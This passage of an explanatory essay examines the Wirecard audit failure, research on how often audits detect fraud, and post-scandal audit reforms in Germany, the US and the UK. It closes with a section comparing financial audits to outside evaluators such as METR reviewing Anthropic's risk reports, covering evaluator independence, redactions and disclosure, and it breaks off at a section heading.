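Wirecard's supervisory board, which oversees the executives, hired KPMG, a rival audit firm, in October 2019 to examine the allegations. In its *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020), KPMG said it could not determine whether the third-party revenue for 2016 to 2018 existed.

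This was mainly because KPMG lacked the evidence it needed. The partners would not cooperate fully, and KPMG received no contracts between them and their merchants, no records of individual payments, and no bank statements or bank confirmations for the escrow accounts. Schirp & Partner quote KPMG's explanation that the first trustee had not sent the bank's documents.

Wirecard also took months to supply some documents, never supplied others, and kept postponing interviews. Almost all the documents it did supply were electronic copies that KPMG could not authenticate. The executives told KPMG that they kept no minutes of their meetings. By the end of the investigation, they had not signed the final letter KPMG requested, in which managers formally vouch for the information they have given.

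KPMG received confirmations that the partners had sent to EY, along with their account statements and screenshots of payment volumes. It decided that this evidence was not enough for a forensic investigation because it covered only the relationship between Wirecard and the partners. KPMG wanted to trace payments all the way from the merchants. An audit does not usually go this far, and KPMG notes that forensic work sometimes requires stronger evidence.

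One part of the investigation seemed to favor Wirecard. The company had moved the partners' payments to its own computer system in 2019, and it gave KPMG more than 200 million records for December of that year. KPMG had so far found no material difference between the records and the accounts, and no strong reason to doubt the data. It stressed that the work was unfinished and that it had not yet checked how Wirecard extracted the data. If the business did not exist, the records must have been false or have described something else. As with forged invoices, testing more items does not help an auditor detect fraud when one side has produced all of them.

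Wirecard received the report early on April 28, 2020, and described it very differently. The company announced in *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020) that KPMG had found no evidence for the accusations of false accounting. Five days later, it claimed in *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) that the revenue had been "verified" to the standard of an annual audit. It cited the confirmations from partners and trustees, the same kind of evidence that KPMG had found insufficient.

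EY saw a draft of KPMG's report the day before publication. According to ZDNet's *Auditor warned Wirecard KPMG report needed ‘context’ ahead of accounts scandal*, which cites the Financial Times, EY warned Wirecard that on paper KPMG could not account for about half of Wirecard's revenue and all of its operating profit, and worried that readers might misinterpret this without more context. KPMG could not verify the revenue, which was itself a reason for EY to be cautious.

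### The collapse

By the time of the 2019 audit, Wirecard had replaced its trustee and claimed that the money was in the Philippines. EY received letters dated March 16 and 17, 2020, apparently from two banks there, naming Wirecard companies as the owners of the funds. The letters looked like better evidence than one from a trustee, but KPMG, which saw copies, wanted replies from the office at each bank that normally handled such requests. The pandemic had delayed those replies, so KPMG declined to judge whether the letters were reliable.

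EY also reportedly asked Wirecard to move €440 million from the Philippines to Germany as a test, and the money never came. In June, EY reached the head offices of the two banks, BDO Unibank and the Bank of the Philippine Islands, and they said the documents were false. The banks said junior employees appeared to have been involved. If so, a letter could have been forged even if it came from a real branch.

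A January 2024 court decision (Omnilex, 2024) describes what followed. Wirecard announced that EY lacked sufficient evidence for €1.9 billion in trustee accounts, about a quarter of the group's total assets, and that someone seemed to have given EY false confirmations to deceive it. On June 22 Wirecard said that the money probably did not exist, and three days later it filed for insolvency. Marsalek had already fled, and German police arrested the chief executive, Markus Braun.

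### What APAS found and how EY replied

APAS, Germany's audit regulator, announced in April 2023 that EY had breached its professional duties in the audits for 2016, 2017 and 2018. It fined the firm €500,000 and banned it for two years from taking on new audits of companies "of public interest", such as listed companies and banks. EY could keep its existing clients, according to Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures*. Some clients, including Commerzbank, had already decided to change auditors.

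APAS also fined five current and former EY auditors between €23,000 and €300,000. It dropped seven other cases because the auditors had given up their licenses, as Compliance Chief 360's *EY Germany Fined Over Wirecard Audits* reports. APAS said the law does not allow a separate penalty for each breach. It published no details of what EY had done wrong, so other auditors could learn little from the decision. The ban probably hurt EY more than the fine, which was small compared with the missing €1.9 billion.

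According to a court decision in WPK Magazin (2026), the journal of the German auditors' chamber, a critic in the German parliament's inquiry accused EY of "serious failures". The critic could not understand how EY had issued an unqualified opinion on the 2016 accounts, given the documents it had.

Since June 2020, EY has said publicly that Wirecard was an elaborate fraud in which people in several countries set out to deceive investors and the auditor. It argued that even very thorough audits may not uncover such a conspiracy, and pointed out that its own work had exposed the false confirmations for 2019.

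This defense is partly right. Shanmugaratnam's conviction confirms that people outside Wirecard lied to EY, and in 2020 EY did keep asking until the banks' head offices answered. But the defense explains the earlier audits poorly. An auditor might not recognize a false letter from a trustee, but could still ask the trustee's bank about the money. For three years EY did not ask that bank, OCBC, although this was the question most likely to reveal the deception. As far as anyone has shown, the conspirators had no accomplice there.

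### The court cases

Braun, Bellenhaus and Wirecard's former chief accountant have been on trial in Munich since December 2022. Bellenhaus is the prosecution's main witness and has confirmed most of its case. Braun says that he is innocent, that the third-party business was real, and that Marsalek and others stole the profits without his knowledge.

In September 2026 the judges called this theory speculation. According to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026), the presiding judge, Markus Födisch, said the court had found no sign that the business with the partners existed and no evidence of the theft Braun described. The judges also warned Braun that they might confiscate nearly €39 million if they convicted him.

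These remarks came before the verdict, which the court plans to give on January 14, 2027, after more than 300 days of hearings, as reported on December 3 in Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard* (2026). The prosecutors must first say what sentences they want, and Braun intends to speak for an entire day (Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil*, 2026). The parties dispute who committed the fraud, but nobody at the trial disputes that it took place and was worth billions.

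Investors have concentrated on EY because it still has money and Wirecard's former managers mostly do not. In Germany, a court can use a procedure called a model case to settle questions common to thousands of investors' claims. In February 2025 Bavaria's highest court ruled that claims against EY did not belong in the Wirecard model case, and the Federal Court of Justice upheld this in October 2026. The procedure covers false information given to the market, and the judges reasoned that Wirecard's executives had published the accounts, including EY's opinion. Knauth's *Wirecard-Skandal* (2026) reports that the lead investor and 1,076 others appealed, and that 566 more joined later.

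The decision did not clear EY. The Bavarian ruling excludes claims over an auditor's breach of duty from the model case under the version of the law in force until July 2024, but investors can still bring those claims separately (Gesetze Bayern, 2025). Their lawyers welcomed the October decision because they want to restart lawsuits that had been on hold, according to *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026). A Munich regional court dismissed some shareholders' individual claims against EY in 2021, and those cases went to appeal. More than six years after the collapse, the courts have not made a final decision on whether EY must compensate shareholders.

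### Whether the new rules would have exposed the missing cash

**The review of the supervisors.** The European Commission asked ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, to examine how German supervisors had handled Wirecard. At the time, a private panel called FREP checked listed companies' accounts first, and BaFin could take over if it had substantial doubts about FREP's work. ESMA's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) found that both had enough skilled staff. But FREP had overlooked warnings in the international press and did not select Wirecard's 2015, 2016 or 2017 accounts for examination at the time, and BaFin did not ask it to.

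FREP was examining the 2014 accounts when new allegations appeared, and ESMA thought FREP should have investigated the allegations more skeptically. BaFin requested an examination in 2019, but the two did not extend it to the third-party business until October, months after the newspaper had questioned whether the revenue existed. They also disagreed about who was responsible for cases of suspected fraud, and confidentiality rules sometimes kept them from sharing information. Some BaFin employees who gathered information about market abuse had traded Wirecard's securities.

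If these faults had been corrected, supervisors would have examined Wirecard sooner, but they might still not have discovered that the cash was missing. FREP depended on companies to cooperate. If Wirecard had given FREP the same letters and screenshots it gave EY, FREP would have needed a reason to distrust them and a way to check them with the bank. ESMA doubted that either body had the powers to get the information it needed from auditors and others when it suspected a crime.

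Germany's parliament passed the Financial Market Integrity Strengthening Act (*Finanzmarktintegritätsstärkungsgesetz*, or FISG) in 2021. It ended FREP's role in checking company accounts and made BaFin solely responsible from January 2022. BaFin can now demand information from a company's auditors, banks and business partners, and it can search premises with a judge's permission. The act also restricts private share trading by BaFin employees.

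These powers would have given BaFin a good chance of exposing the fraud in 2019, if it had been willing to investigate Wirecard. A search in Munich might have found Marsalek's draft letters or the email from Bellenhaus. The escrow accounts would have been harder to check, because BaFin cannot compel a bank in Singapore to answer and would have needed help from the authorities there. BaFin's attitude was the larger obstacle, since in early 2019 it used the powers it already had against short sellers and journalists.

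The FISG also requires listed companies to change their audit firm after ten years. EY had audited Wirecard's group accounts since 2009, so a new firm would have taken over for the 2019 audit, during which EY itself discovered the problem. A new auditor might have asked for the bank's records sooner, but EY would still have done the 2016 to 2018 audits. The act also requires lead partners to hand over after five years instead of seven, which might have put someone less used to the trustee arrangement in charge.

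The act raised the limit on what a listed company can claim from a negligent auditor to €16 million, from €4 million, and there is no limit for gross negligence. This gives audit firms a reason to chase a missing bank confirmation, though they may also respond by charging more or turning down risky clients. The act also requires listed companies to have effective internal controls and stronger audit committees. Such controls would have helped less at Wirecard, because a member of the executive board was involved in arranging the false letters.

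The PCAOB adopted a new US confirmation standard, AS 2310, in 2023. It applies to audits of financial years ending on or after June 15, 2025, and replaces a standard from the early 1990s that did not specifically require auditors to confirm cash. AS 2310 would not have covered Wirecard, which was not listed in the US, but it deals with the problem more directly than the FISG does because it requires auditors to get evidence from whoever holds the cash. International standards leave auditors more discretion over when to seek confirmations.

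An auditor who read the rule narrowly might still have accepted Citadelle's letters, because Citadelle was a third party that claimed to hold the money and EY had corresponded with it directly. But the PCAOB also expects auditors to consider whether the person replying is knowledgeable and unbiased. EY should have had doubts on both points when a small firm of company secretaries said it held tens of millions of euros for a large foreign client. The obvious way to settle those doubts was to ask OCBC, and a truthful reply would have exposed the missing cash in 2016.

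AS 2310 would also have helped with the letters from the Philippines, because it requires auditors to check where a reply came from. But auditors still depend on the honesty of the person who answers. If the conspirators had recruited someone in the bank department that handles audit requests, EY could have followed every step and still received a false confirmation. EY would then have needed a different test, such as asking Wirecard to move the money.

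## How often audits detect fraud

Enron, WorldCom and Wirecard are famous partly because their audits failed, so they cannot show how often audits succeed. The detection rate is the share of all frauds that auditors find. Researchers can count some of the frauds auditors found but can only estimate the total, because people who get away with fraud do not report it.

### Who exposes large frauds

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at US companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They drew the cases from shareholder lawsuits, because lawyers sue almost automatically when a large company's share price drops sharply. They left out suits that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. The companies in the sample settled, nearly always without admitting wrongdoing, so some cases may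 have been negligence or honest mistakes.

The researchers read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first revealed the problem. They credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal with exposing Enron, although the press called an employee, Sherron Watkins, the whistleblower. In 64 cases the company itself revealed the fraud, usually after a change of managers or a financial crisis. The table shows the main groups that exposed the other 152.

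| Who exposed the fraud | Share of 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

Auditors exposed about 16 of the 216 frauds, or 7%. Auditors and employees were the only groups that relied mostly on inside information, so lack of access does not explain the low figure. Dyck and colleagues found that auditors had a financial reason to keep quiet. Half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client within the year or shortly afterwards, compared with about 15% of auditors at companies where someone else exposed it. Half is only eight auditors, but chance does not easily explain so large a difference.

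The auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. The researchers link this to SAS 99, the 2002 standard that introduced the tests for management override. But auditors also had new legal duties by then and had just watched Andersen collapse, so the standard may explain only part of the increase.

The sample leaves out frauds that nobody discovered and frauds that someone stopped before they became public. The study therefore understates how often auditors detect fraud if they are especially good at stopping it early, and overstates it if they miss many frauds that nobody else finds either.

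### How much fraud goes undetected

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used Andersen's collapse to estimate the number of hidden frauds. Andersen's clients all had to find new auditors, who had good reason to check the old accounts carefully. Journalists, investors and short sellers were also searching these companies for the next Enron. Other companies received less scrutiny.

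Suppose nine in every 100 companies were committing fraud, whoever their auditor was. If the extra scrutiny exposed all nine among Andersen's former clients, and ordinary scrutiny exposed three in every 100 elsewhere, then people normally detect a third of frauds. In general:

detection rate = share of other companies caught ÷ share of former Andersen clients caught

The study compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large US companies. It counted misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so no company could have known about the extra scrutiny when its misconduct began. The calculation used four measures of misconduct.

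| Measure | Cases | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged fraud that an auditor helped expose | 21 | 29% |
| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Shareholder fraud suits | 63 | 47% |
| SEC accounting and auditing enforcement | 59 | 52% |

Their best estimate is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. It combines the first two measures, which they prefer because a new auditor is more likely to find false accounting than, say, a secret price-fixing agreement.

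In an average year, about 3.4% of large companies were allegedly committing securities fraud that was later exposed. Dividing this by 0.33, the estimated share of fraud that gets exposed, suggests that about 10% of large companies were committing fraud, with a range of 7% to 14%. The same method suggests that 41% of companies misreported their accounts in ways that went beyond clerical errors.

The method assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. They repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny should have faded, and found no significant difference. The result depends heavily on this assumption. If Andersen's clients had committed 50% more fraud than other companies, the true detection rate would be about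 50%.

The method also assumes that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among Andersen's former clients, which is unlikely. If some stayed hidden, the normal detection rate is below 33%, and fraud is more common than the study estimates.

A bigger weakness is that 168 of the 189 cases behind the 33% figure are companies that corrected their accounts, and many of those companies may have made honest mistakes. The estimate based on fraud that auditors exposed is similar, but it rests on only 21 cases. The study is good evidence that much misconduct stays hidden, but weaker evidence that two-thirds of deliberate fraud does.

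The 33% figure covers frauds exposed by anyone, including journalists and employees, so it is not the success rate of audits. If auditors expose 7% of the known frauds, and the known frauds are a third of the total, auditors publicly expose about one large fraud in 40. This estimate is very rough because the two studies define fraud differently. It also excludes any fraud that an auditor stopped before the company published its accounts.

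### What fraud examiners report

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members every two years. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases that members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43% of them, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Internal auditors found 15%, and managers found 13% through their reviews. External auditors found about 2%, although 83% of the organizations had an external audit of their accounts.

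Most of the cases behind the 2% figure were thefts that an external auditor would not be looking for, so the figure does not show that audits are useless against fraud, although people often quote it that way. About 90% of the cases involved employees stealing or misusing assets, with a median loss of $100,000. At a company with a materiality threshold of €4 million, as in the earlier example, an auditor could miss a theft of that size and still be right that the accounts were fairly stated. Only 6% involved false financial statements, with a median loss of $1 million. The frauds that external auditors found were larger than average, with a median loss of more than $300,000.

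The sample contains cases members chose to submit, and 43% of those with a known location came from the US and Canada. It includes only frauds that somebody discovered and asked a specialist to investigate. The survey is more useful for showing how organizations discover ordinary theft. A company would probably find more theft with a trusted hotline than with a longer external audit.

### What inspectors find in audit files

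PCAOB inspectors review the quality of audits whether or not anyone suspects fraud. They publish their most serious findings in Part I.A of each firm's inspection report. A Part I.A deficiency means the firm signed its opinion without enough good evidence to support it.

*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the latest inspection figures for the six largest US firms, including the four known as the Big Four.

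| Share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The Big Four's combined deficiency rate fell from 20% in 2024 to 8% in 2025. Smaller firms tend to do worse. The rate for all firms the PCAOB inspected was 39% in 2024, down from 46% in 2023, according to its *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that an October 2026 PCAOB staff report found further improvement across a broad range of firms in 2025.

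These percentages do not apply to audits in general, because inspectors mostly choose the riskier ones. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) covers 64 audits. Inspectors picked 48 for their risk and 12 at random, and a team studying particular topics picked the other four. All three deficient audits were among the 48 picked for risk. The 12 random audits are too few to show much about the rest of Deloitte's work. Even if one audit in five were deficient, a random sample of 12 would have a 7% chance of including none of them.

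A deficiency also does not prove that there was a misstatement. In one of the three audits, Deloitte tested no controls over the prices that a consumer-goods company used to record some of its revenue, and it took too small a sample, but the revenue may still have been correct.

In the profession's defense, the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* warns readers not to treat inspection results as a ranking of firms or as typical of their work. But if a company's accounts were false, inspectors would often not know, because they see only the auditor's files and what the company has published, and have no direct access to its books or managers. A forged bank letter that fooled the auditor would probably look like good evidence to the inspector too.

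It is also unclear whether audits improved as much in 2025 as the figures suggest. EY attributes the improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) suggests that the PCAOB may have become more lenient under its new board. The Big Four's rate fell to 8%, but it would have been 14% to 17% if the earlier trend had continued. The article puts the odds that chance alone explains the fall at one in 14,000. It also notes that the PCAOB dated all four reports the same day in 2025 but spread them over nine weeks in 2026, perhaps because some firms had persuaded the board to remove findings.

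The article describes this as speculation, since the law keeps such challenges secret. Its calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation for the improvement, but it cannot show whether audits got better, inspections got easier, or different audits were chosen for inspection. The PCAOB warns that it examines a different mix each year. Regulators in other countries have not seen the same improvement. Their 2025 survey found slightly more listed-company audits with problems than the year before, continuing a rise that began in 2022, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*.

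### Corrections and deterrence

Auditors also reply that counts of exposed frauds miss much of the value of their work. Suppose an auditor notices that a company has recorded €5 million of next year's sales in this year's accounts. The finance director calls it a mistake and corrects it, and the company publishes accurate figures. Investors never hear about it, and even the auditor may not know whether it was fraud.

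Researchers can study these corrections in China, where regulators have collected companies' profit figures from before and after the audit. *The Effect of Audit Adjustments on Earnings Quality* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2016) used this data and found that auditors' changes generally made profit a better guide to future profit. This is direct evidence that audits improve accounts before publication, though it cannot show how many of the original errors were deliberate.

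Deterrence is harder to measure. Almost every listed company has an audit, so there is no similar group of unaudited companies to compare them with. The best evidence comes from government audits, where researchers have been able to use random selection.

In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Olken studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Villages normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit, but officials told a randomly chosen group in advance that they were certain to be audited. Engineers later dug samples from the finished roads, estimated what the roads should have cost, and compared this with the villages' reported spending. The guarantee of an audit reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, from a little under 30%. Much of the theft continued, and some village officials gave more of the project's jobs to their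 relatives, which an auditor would find harder to challenge.

Brazil's government chose towns for anti-corruption audits by public lottery. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8%, and attributed this mainly to officials' greater fear of legal punishment.

These experiments show that the prospect of an audit can deter dishonesty. They are weaker evidence about company audits, because the villages and towns did not choose or pay their auditors, and the auditors were looking for stolen money. A finance director who already expects an audit every year, and knows roughly what the auditor will test, may be harder to deter.

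Even a small deterrent effect could be worth paying for. Dyck and colleagues (2023) estimate that fraud cost shareholders of US listed companies $254 billion in 2004, while complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act cost companies about $20 billion a year. The act would have paid for itself if it cut the share of companies starting a fraud by one percentage point, a tenth of the estimated 10%, but nobody has shown whether it did. The cost of fraud is also uncertain because it depends on an estimate of how much fraud stays hidden.

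### The expectation gap

Accountants have used the term "expectation gap" since the 1970s for the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what auditors undertake to do, but the disagreement about fraud is much older.

In 1896 the English Court of Appeal ruled that the auditors of the Kingston Cotton Mill did not have to repay dividends the company had paid from profits that did not exist. For years the mill's manager had exaggerated the amount and value of its cotton and yarn, and the auditors had accepted his signed figures without checking the stock. They could have found grounds for suspicion by adding purchases to the opening stock and subtracting sales. Lord Justice Lopes said an auditor "is a watch-dog, but not a bloodhound", and the court held that the auditors were entitled to trust an apparently honest manager when nothing had made them suspicious.

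Auditors have quoted the phrase ever since, but auditing standards have become stricter. After the McKesson & Robbins scandal, auditors could no longer accept management's inventory figures without checking them, and they must now look for material fraud even when nothing seems wrong.

ACCA, a global accountants' body, surveyed 11,000 people in 11 countries in 2019, and about 70% thought audits should evolve to prevent companies from failing. But a company with accurate accounts can still fail if customers stop buying its products. In an interview quoted by Dyck and colleagues, the head of one of the Big Four complained that investors treat an audit as an assurance of a company's financial health, when it concerns the accuracy of accounts based on information the company supplies.

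Many in the profession conclude that auditors should explain their work better. The Center for Audit Quality argued this when it asked the PCAOB to keep its longer description of what audits cannot do. Explaining is easy, and it may stop investors from relying on a promise that auditors never made. However, it does not help auditors find fraud, and it is convenient for firms that want to avoid being sued.

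Others want to widen the auditor's duty. Porter's *An Empirical Study of the Audit Expectation-Performance Gap* (1993) gives them some support. She asked auditors, company officials, financial professionals and members of the public in New Zealand which duties auditors had, which they should have and how well they performed them. She attributed 34% of the gap to unreasonable expectations and 16% to auditors' poor performance of existing duties. The other 50% came from duties that the rules did not require but that seemed worth their cost. On those figures, educating the public could close only about a third of the gap. The shares depend on which duties Porter listed and which she counted as reasonable. Standards have also become stricter since her survey.

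### The Brydon review and the UK reforms

The British government commissioned a review of auditing after Carillion, a large construction and outsourcing company, collapsed in January 2018. Donald Brydon, a former chairman of the London Stock Exchange, led the review and reported in December 2019. He proposed that auditors have an explicit duty "to endeavour to detect material fraud in all reasonable ways". They would receive training in forensic accounting and fraud awareness, and have access to a register of past frauds. Directors would publish an annual statement on what they had done to prevent and detect material fraud, and the auditor would report on it.

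In principle, Brydon's duty is close to the existing one, since reasonable assurance already covers material fraud. The practical difference would come from the training, the public reporting, and how strictly a court or regulator read "all reasonable ways". An auditor who had skipped an obvious check, as EY did when it failed to write to Wirecard's supposed bank in Singapore, would find it harder to blame the inherent limits of an audit.

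The UK adopted only part of the plan. In 2021 its audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, revised the British version of ISA 240 to clarify auditors' existing duty to look for material fraud. In July 2023 the government put regulations before Parliament that would have required the largest companies to publish the fraud statement, but it withdrew them in October after companies complained about the reporting burden. In July 2024 a new government promised a draft bill to replace the Financial Reporting Council with a more powerful regulator, but it dropped the proposal in January 2026.

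Other changes have put more responsibility on companies. Since September 2025, a large organization can be prosecuted if an employee commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent such fraud. For financial years starting in 2026, the UK's corporate governance code asks boards of listed companies to declare whether their most important controls worked. The code does not require an auditor to check the declaration, and a company may decline to make it if it explains why.

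## What an AI developer controls when it is audited

A listed company must have an audit every year, and if it refuses to hand over a document, its auditor can cite a standard that requires the document. An AI developer usually decides whether to invite an outside evaluator, and the two agree on terms by contract. The best-documented examples involve METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. It has done much of its recent work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

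### Who chooses the evaluator and sets the terms

Anthropic picks the organizations that evaluate it. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) names METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic wants its evaluators to be independent, which rules out holding shares in the company. It has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. At a US listed company, the audit committee hires the auditor so that executives cannot, but no such rule applies to AI evaluators.

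According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though developers give it free use of their models. It can afford this because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Unlike Andersen at Enron, METR has no large fee to lose, but it could lose access to the models.

METR needs developers' permission for most of its work. It lists 15 model evaluations since 2023 and did 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders cannot test a model that a company keeps for internal use unless the company consents.

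Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from the audit. He is right about authority, but METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic more than once. In May 2026, for example, METR (2026) found that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion about AI speeding up research. METR thought a staff survey cited in the report provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and the way Anthropic had framed it.

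The terms have changed from one project to the next. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the redacted draft and the full one, so METR could see what was redacted for the public. Anthropic again shared a full version for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). But a full report does not necessarily include the evidence behind it. The report that METR criticized in May relied heavily on non-public evidence, and METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that it had not considered whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

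In a pilot covering February 16 to March 16, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. METR gave each company a private report, and the company could then approve which non-public evidence METR used, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies held back nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

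When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it also asked OpenAI to vouch for itself by answering an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers increased its confidence that the test results were not misleading. Financial auditors collect a similar letter from managers, which is useful because it puts a possible lie in writing, but the letter is still a claim by management. METR left details of the checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning out of the public version of the report. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, said that none of the omissions affected METR's conclusions.

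Anthropic had the right to veto a review published on October 20, 2026, and to redact any part of it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that Anthropic did neither and that METR changed none of its conclusions. An unused veto still makes a favorable review less convincing, because readers cannot know whether a harsher one would have been published. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and expected the terms of future reviews to be different.

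By then Anthropic had announced that it was giving six METR staff almost the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessors have, along with company hardware and office space. A Japanese news site reported that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*).

### The assessment of November 2026

In its largest project at Anthropic so far, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. If AI models help build their successors, dangerous abilities could arrive sooner than outsiders expect. METR published its findings on November 5, 2026, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

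METR staff worked on its assessment of Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with effort equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR describing its access as "unprecedented". The access included measurements from training runs, the computing power used for each kind of training, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

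METR alone decided its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Nearly all of METR's evidence was therefore Anthropic's own records and its employees' answers. Financial auditors consider such evidence weaker than evidence from outsiders such as banks, but no outsider keeps a record of how fast a company's research is going.

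METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Most of the team held this view. The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
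|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |
| Index scores, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index scores, other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index scores, including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. Readers with only the published index scores could reasonably believe the speed-up was much smaller, so the overall judgment depends a good deal on evidence they cannot see.

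Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR wrote that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The redacted items include estimates of progress in training methods and details of what might slow the research down. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

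Anthropic told METR it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post that Brinsa quotes from the Associated Press, he defended them, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. In its October announcement, Anthropic had also said that it was keeping some safety information private because malicious people could use it.

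These reasons are plausible. A description of what makes Anthropic's research faster would be valuable to its rivals, and faster progress elsewhere could increase the danger METR was studying. But Anthropic could give the same reasons for removing evidence that embarrassed it, and a reader could not tell which kind of material had been removed. The main protection is that METR saw everything before Anthropic redacted it and could warn readers where a cut mattered.

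Financial auditors also keep most of their evidence private. Investors see the opinion on a company's accounts but not the bank's letter. But PCAOB inspectors can open the auditor's file and compare it with a published standard. No regulator inspects METR's files in this way, and there is no agreement on how much evidence its conclusion needed.

Halfway through METR's work, and before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making its models more capable. In a financial audit, a restriction like this is a scope limitation, and the auditor must consider whether it affects the opinion. METR disclosed the change, but it had no standard form of opinion to qualify. An audit regulator would also have been interested that one member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague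 without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Bot Mutiny also reports METR's warning that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### What Anthropic had told the public in August

METR also compared Anthropic's private and public statements about how much AI had sped up the company's research. In the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), released in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been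 more informative than "less than two".

The public statement was true on the central estimate. But a reader would probably have understood "not yet" to mean that Anthropic was clearly below two, when its staff thought it might already have passed two. The difference between 1.97 and 2 mattered because of how Anthropic had phrased its claim, just as a small misstatement matters when it turns a loss into a profit.

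In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The episode is partly to Anthropic's credit, because METR could compare the public summary with the full private version only after the company had shared it. It is also a reason to doubt public summaries that no outsider has compared with the full text.

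### The developer's counterparts of override

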